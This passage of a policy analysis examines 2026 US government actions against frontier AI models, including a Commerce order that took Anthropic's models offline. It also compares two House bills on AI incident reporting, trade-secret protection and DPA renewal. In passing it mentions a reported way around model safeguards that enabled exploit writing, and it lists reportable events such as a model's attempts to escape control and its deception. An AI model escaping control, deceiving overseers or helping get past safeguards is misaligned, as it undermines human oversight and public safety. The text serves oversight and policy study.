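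Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

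Lutnick relied on export-control law, not the DPA. His letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three BIS advisory opinions had indicated that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein still found the government's authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

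The administration said the models were too risky to spread freely. Public reports said an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation handled such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said companies now knew that BIS had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

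That remark is the best evidence for the critics' charge that Trump had created a licensing system in practice. An R Street Institute article called the Fable directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed to OpenAI's later release of GPT-5.6, which the company limited to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

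OpenAI could apparently have legally refused, because no rule required approval before release. But it had good reason to agree, having just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It objected mainly to the secrecy and the lack of rules, and wanted Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to court review. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

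### Who held to one view

The free-market critics were the most consistent. Chilson and Thierer had both testified against Biden's order. After Lutnick's letter, they wrote in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that the country might be "on the road to something far worse" than an agency that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The Cato Institute noted that Huddleston, the third critic at the 2024 hearing, called the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic an overstep by the executive branch. In October 2026, her colleague Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* criticized administrations of both parties for using the Act to intervene in the economy.

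Rounds, who had criticized Biden over a questionnaire, was much more cautious under Trump. Asked in March 2026 about the supply chain designation, he said he would not comment until he had a full briefing, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*. Several other Republicans who spoke to NOTUS also avoided judging Hegseth's decision. This does not show that Rounds had changed his mind, because he did not endorse the designation and it was not a use of the DPA.

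The Democrats are harder to accuse of inconsistency, because one can believe that the DPA lets the president question a company but not rewrite its contracts. The Act's text gives that view some support. Connolly's 2024 argument that a president may act because Congress has not is more awkward for his party. Hegseth could have made the same argument about military AI, for which Congress had also set no substantive rules.

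The Trump administration changed its position the most. Trump had campaigned on repealing what he called Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and he revoked it on his first day back in office. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act to require developers to answer questions, but left them free to release their models. Within 18 months of revoking it, Trump's officials had threatened to use the same Act to dictate how a developer supplied its model, and had used another law to force two models off the market.

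## Would an act of Congress do the job better, and what happens to trade secrets?

AI developers have to hand over information that their rivals want, whichever law the government uses to question them. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and it loses legal protection once it becomes public.

Most of the information required under Biden's order is sensitive in this way. From a company's training plans for the next six months, a competitor could learn roughly when its next model will arrive and how much computing power is behind it. A description of how the company guards its weights would help a thief. Red-team results list known flaws, some perhaps not yet fixed, which a criminal could exploit and a plaintiff could quote in court. The location of a computing cluster is probably the least sensitive item, since large data centers are hard to hide.

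### How well Section 705 protects survey answers

Section 705(d) forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential information unless withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Under its survey regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats every answer as confidential, and the under secretary who runs the bureau decides on any release. An official who willfully breaks the confidentiality rule faces the same penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

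A company may also request confidential treatment itself. This is worth doing even though BIS already treats all answers as confidential, because Section 705(d) protects information whenever the company has requested it. That protection would remain if BIS stopped doing so.

The exception for national defense could be wide because Congress defined the term broadly. The regulations do not require the under secretary to warn a company or hear its objections before releasing its answers.

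Leaks were one of the critics' main worries at the 2024 House hearing. The criminal penalty should deter a disloyal official, but it won't stop a foreign hacker. BIS's proposed rule would have had companies email their quarterly notices, which was an odd choice after Raimondo's account was hacked.

The rules do not specify whether giving a company's answers to another agency counts as disclosure. BIS runs most of its surveys at the request of other agencies, so it presumably considers some sharing allowed.

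Companies have the most reason to worry about what the government might do with their answers later. BIS tells survey recipients that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding, but the regulations contain no similar promise about regulation or enforcement. BIS also administers export controls, so a developer that reported under the 2024 rule that its model could find and exploit unknown software flaws would have been telling the bureau that can restrict exports. The Commerce Department later restricted Anthropic's models over much the same kind of risk. Biden's reporting duty had ended long before then, but a developer asked to report today would surely remember the episode.

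This matters for the government too, because BIS can demand a complete answer but cannot easily tell what a company has left out of its red-team results. If a company expects to lose a product launch by being candid, it will probably test less or write less down.

### Two bills that would put reporting in a statute

Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo in 2024 that AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. He sponsors the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose text, dated July 22, is far more demanding than the duty he objected to. These positions are consistent if his objection was to the use of a defense law.

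A month earlier, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had sponsored a narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also in the House. Under both bills, the reports would go to the Commerce Department.

| | DPA duty, as BIS proposed it in 2024 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | American developers training models above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers that the Commerce Department designates |
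| What they report | Training plans, security, weights, red-team results, clusters | Safety incidents, risk assessments, audits | Attempts by a model to escape control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses |
| How soon | Every quarter | 72 hours for incidents; usually every quarter for risks from internal use | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent |
| Who sees it | BIS, and possibly other agencies | Commerce, state attorneys general who opt in, and the public for some reports | Commerce and other agencies; ten congressional leaders and committee chairs learn of certain reports |
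| Use against the developer | No express limit | No express limit | Banned, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $10,000 and a year in prison | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |
| Effect on state law | None stated | Blocks state rules on the same subjects | Blocks only state laws that would make the reports public |

The FRONTIER Act places more requirements on larger developers. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold must report incidents and publish a safety report with each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the government. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a government-licensed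 organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

Neither bill would require developers to report their training plans, as Biden's order did, and neither covers computing clusters. The bills would mostly require information about existing models, whereas BIS had also sought information about planned ones.

The bills differ in how they would treat a dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model can break into industrial control systems, but nobody has used it to do so. Moran's bill would require a report within seven days if the ability could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. In Obernolte's bill, the term "critical safety incident" covers stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model, but not a dangerous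 ability alone. The developer would publish the test results when it released the model. If it was large and already using the model internally, it would also cover the risk in its next summary to the Commerce Department. BIS would have learned of the ability in the next quarterly round of reports.

If someone stole the weights instead, Obernolte's bill would set the shortest deadline, 72 hours after the developer had good reason to believe the theft had happened.

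### Trade secrets under the two bills

Obernolte's bill lets a developer black out trade secrets, security details and its methods of preventing harm before it publishes a report. The developer must explain what kind of material it removed and why, keep the removed text for at least five years and send the Commerce Department a full copy. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the confidential incident reports. But state attorneys general may also opt in to receive them, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

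The FRONTIER Act also has a drafting gap. It expressly exempts the licensed assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records, but not incident reports or the quarterly summaries of risk. The general exemption for confidential business information would probably cover many of them, but companies would no doubt prefer an express exemption.

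Moran's bill deals much more directly with the fear that reports will later be used against the companies that file them. It exempts the reports from public records requests and provides that submitting one does not waive trade secret protection. Nobody may use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Agencies that receive the information from the Commerce Department must follow the same limits. A plaintiff or prosecutor can still prove the same facts with other evidence.

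However, officials may use the information "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. The government could justify forcing a developer to withdraw a model on those grounds. The developer could reply that this amounts to regulation, and the bill does not make clear who would win. Even so, the bill's protection is considerably stronger than anything in the DPA.

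### What the FRONTIER Act would do to presidential power

Obernolte's bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

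This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly refers to the bill's emergency section. Neither the DPA nor current export-control law does.

The limit would block a repeat of Lutnick's June order if he gave catastrophic risk as a substantial reason, but he could try to cite another reason, such as the danger from foreign military-intelligence users. It would not have stopped Hegseth, who wanted to make Anthropic supply a model, not withhold one. BIS could also keep sending surveys under Section 705, because they do not restrict anything.

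The bill would also bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, though a developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing. Lutnick's order lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order under the bill could end without a judge ever considering whether the facts justified it.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that merely use AI, and their protections for children. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers state laws already in force, although the bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them.

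### The bills and the new Congress

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress was then in its final session before Democrats take control in January, as Marketplace reported in *Congress returns to Washington after the "blue wave." What's on the docket?* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will die and have to be reintroduced.

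Obernolte and Moran will then be in the minority. Democratic chairs will decide which AI bills get hearings and can rewrite these two or write new ones. A stricter bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### The DPA expires too

The survey power has outlasted Biden's order, but only because Congress keeps renewing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has reauthorized provisions of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950. It has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025.

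Under BIS's proposed rule, a developer training a large model in autumn 2025 would have owed the agency a report on October 15, during the second lapse, when BIS's power to demand it had expired.

Congress then set a new expiry date of September 30, 2026. It later moved the date to December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026), through a single sentence in a stopgap funding law that it attached to a bill on trade with Africa. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on September 2. These votes are weak evidence of support for the DPA, because a member who opposed the extension would have had to vote against funding the government.

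As of November 30, Congress had not passed another stopgap. Senator Mike Rounds, one of the first critics of Biden's order, sits on the committee that handles government funding. He told reporters that "everybody's talking about" an extension to February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). New funding would not renew the DPA by itself, so Congress would again have to add a sentence renewing it. Otherwise BIS would lose its power to compel answers to the 3D-printing survey less than four weeks after it began sending notices.

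In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act. It would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. Its sponsor, Ohio Republican Warren Davidson, also proposed a House amendment (2026) that would add it to the annual defense bill. In mid-August, the Congressional Research Service noted that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

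H.R. 7688 would make three changes to information gathering:

- The maximum fine for refusing to answer would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The maximum fine for unlawfully disclosing an answer would rise by the same amount.
- The president could not use the power to obtain sensitive personal information.

A fine of $100,000 is still trivial for a leading AI developer. More importantly, none of these changes would settle whether Section 705 covers continuing safety reports. The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as reported in the U.S. House of Representatives, would tighten Title I by deleting the words "or appropriate" from its main grant of power and requiring a declared emergency. If Congress narrowed Title I but left Section 705 unchanged, the government could argue that lawmakers knew how Biden had used the survey power and chose not to stop it. Courts do not always accept arguments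 based on Congress's silence, but this one would be stronger than most.

### Is legislation worth the wait?

The best reason to legislate is that a statute would end most of the argument about authority. A court would not have to decide whether a chemistry test on an AI model helps to administer a law about defense production, and the major questions doctrine would matter little if Congress had clearly required the reports. Constitutional objections would remain, and Obernolte's bill might be open to more of them than Biden's order was, because making companies publish their risk assessments is easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than making them answer a confidential questionnaire.

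A statute would also be harder to undo. Neither bill has an expiry date, and a new president could not end the reporting requirement by signing an order on his first day, though he could fail to carry it out. In 2009, Congress directed the president to appoint an executive director for the committee that coordinates the DPA. No president did so, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress later dropped the requirement. Obernolte's bill partly guards against such neglect by letting state attorneys general who have opted in sue developers that do not report.

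Mehra points out that Congress passes few AI laws and would probably delegate broadly if it passed one. These bills support her point about delegation. Moran's would leave the Commerce Department to decide which developers are covered and let it add new kinds of reportable events. Obernolte's is more specific, but it would still leave the department to set minimum standards for safety plans and license the assessors. Companies might therefore not learn what the law requires until after another round of rulemaking. That would still be an improvement on the DPA, because officials would be filling in a scheme that Congress had designed for AI.

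Delay is the more serious problem. If Obernolte's bill became law on July 1, 2027, the duty to publish a report with each new model would begin immediately. But the Commerce Department would have until late December to set up its system for incident reports, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their safety plans. The licensed assessments could start even later. By contrast, Biden's Commerce Department sent its first survey 88 days after he signed the order.

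BIS could run a time-limited survey under Section 705 while Congress worked on a permanent duty. The survey would give officials some of the information they need, but it would not give companies the protection against later use that Moran's bill offers. BIS could promise some of that protection in the survey's cover letter.
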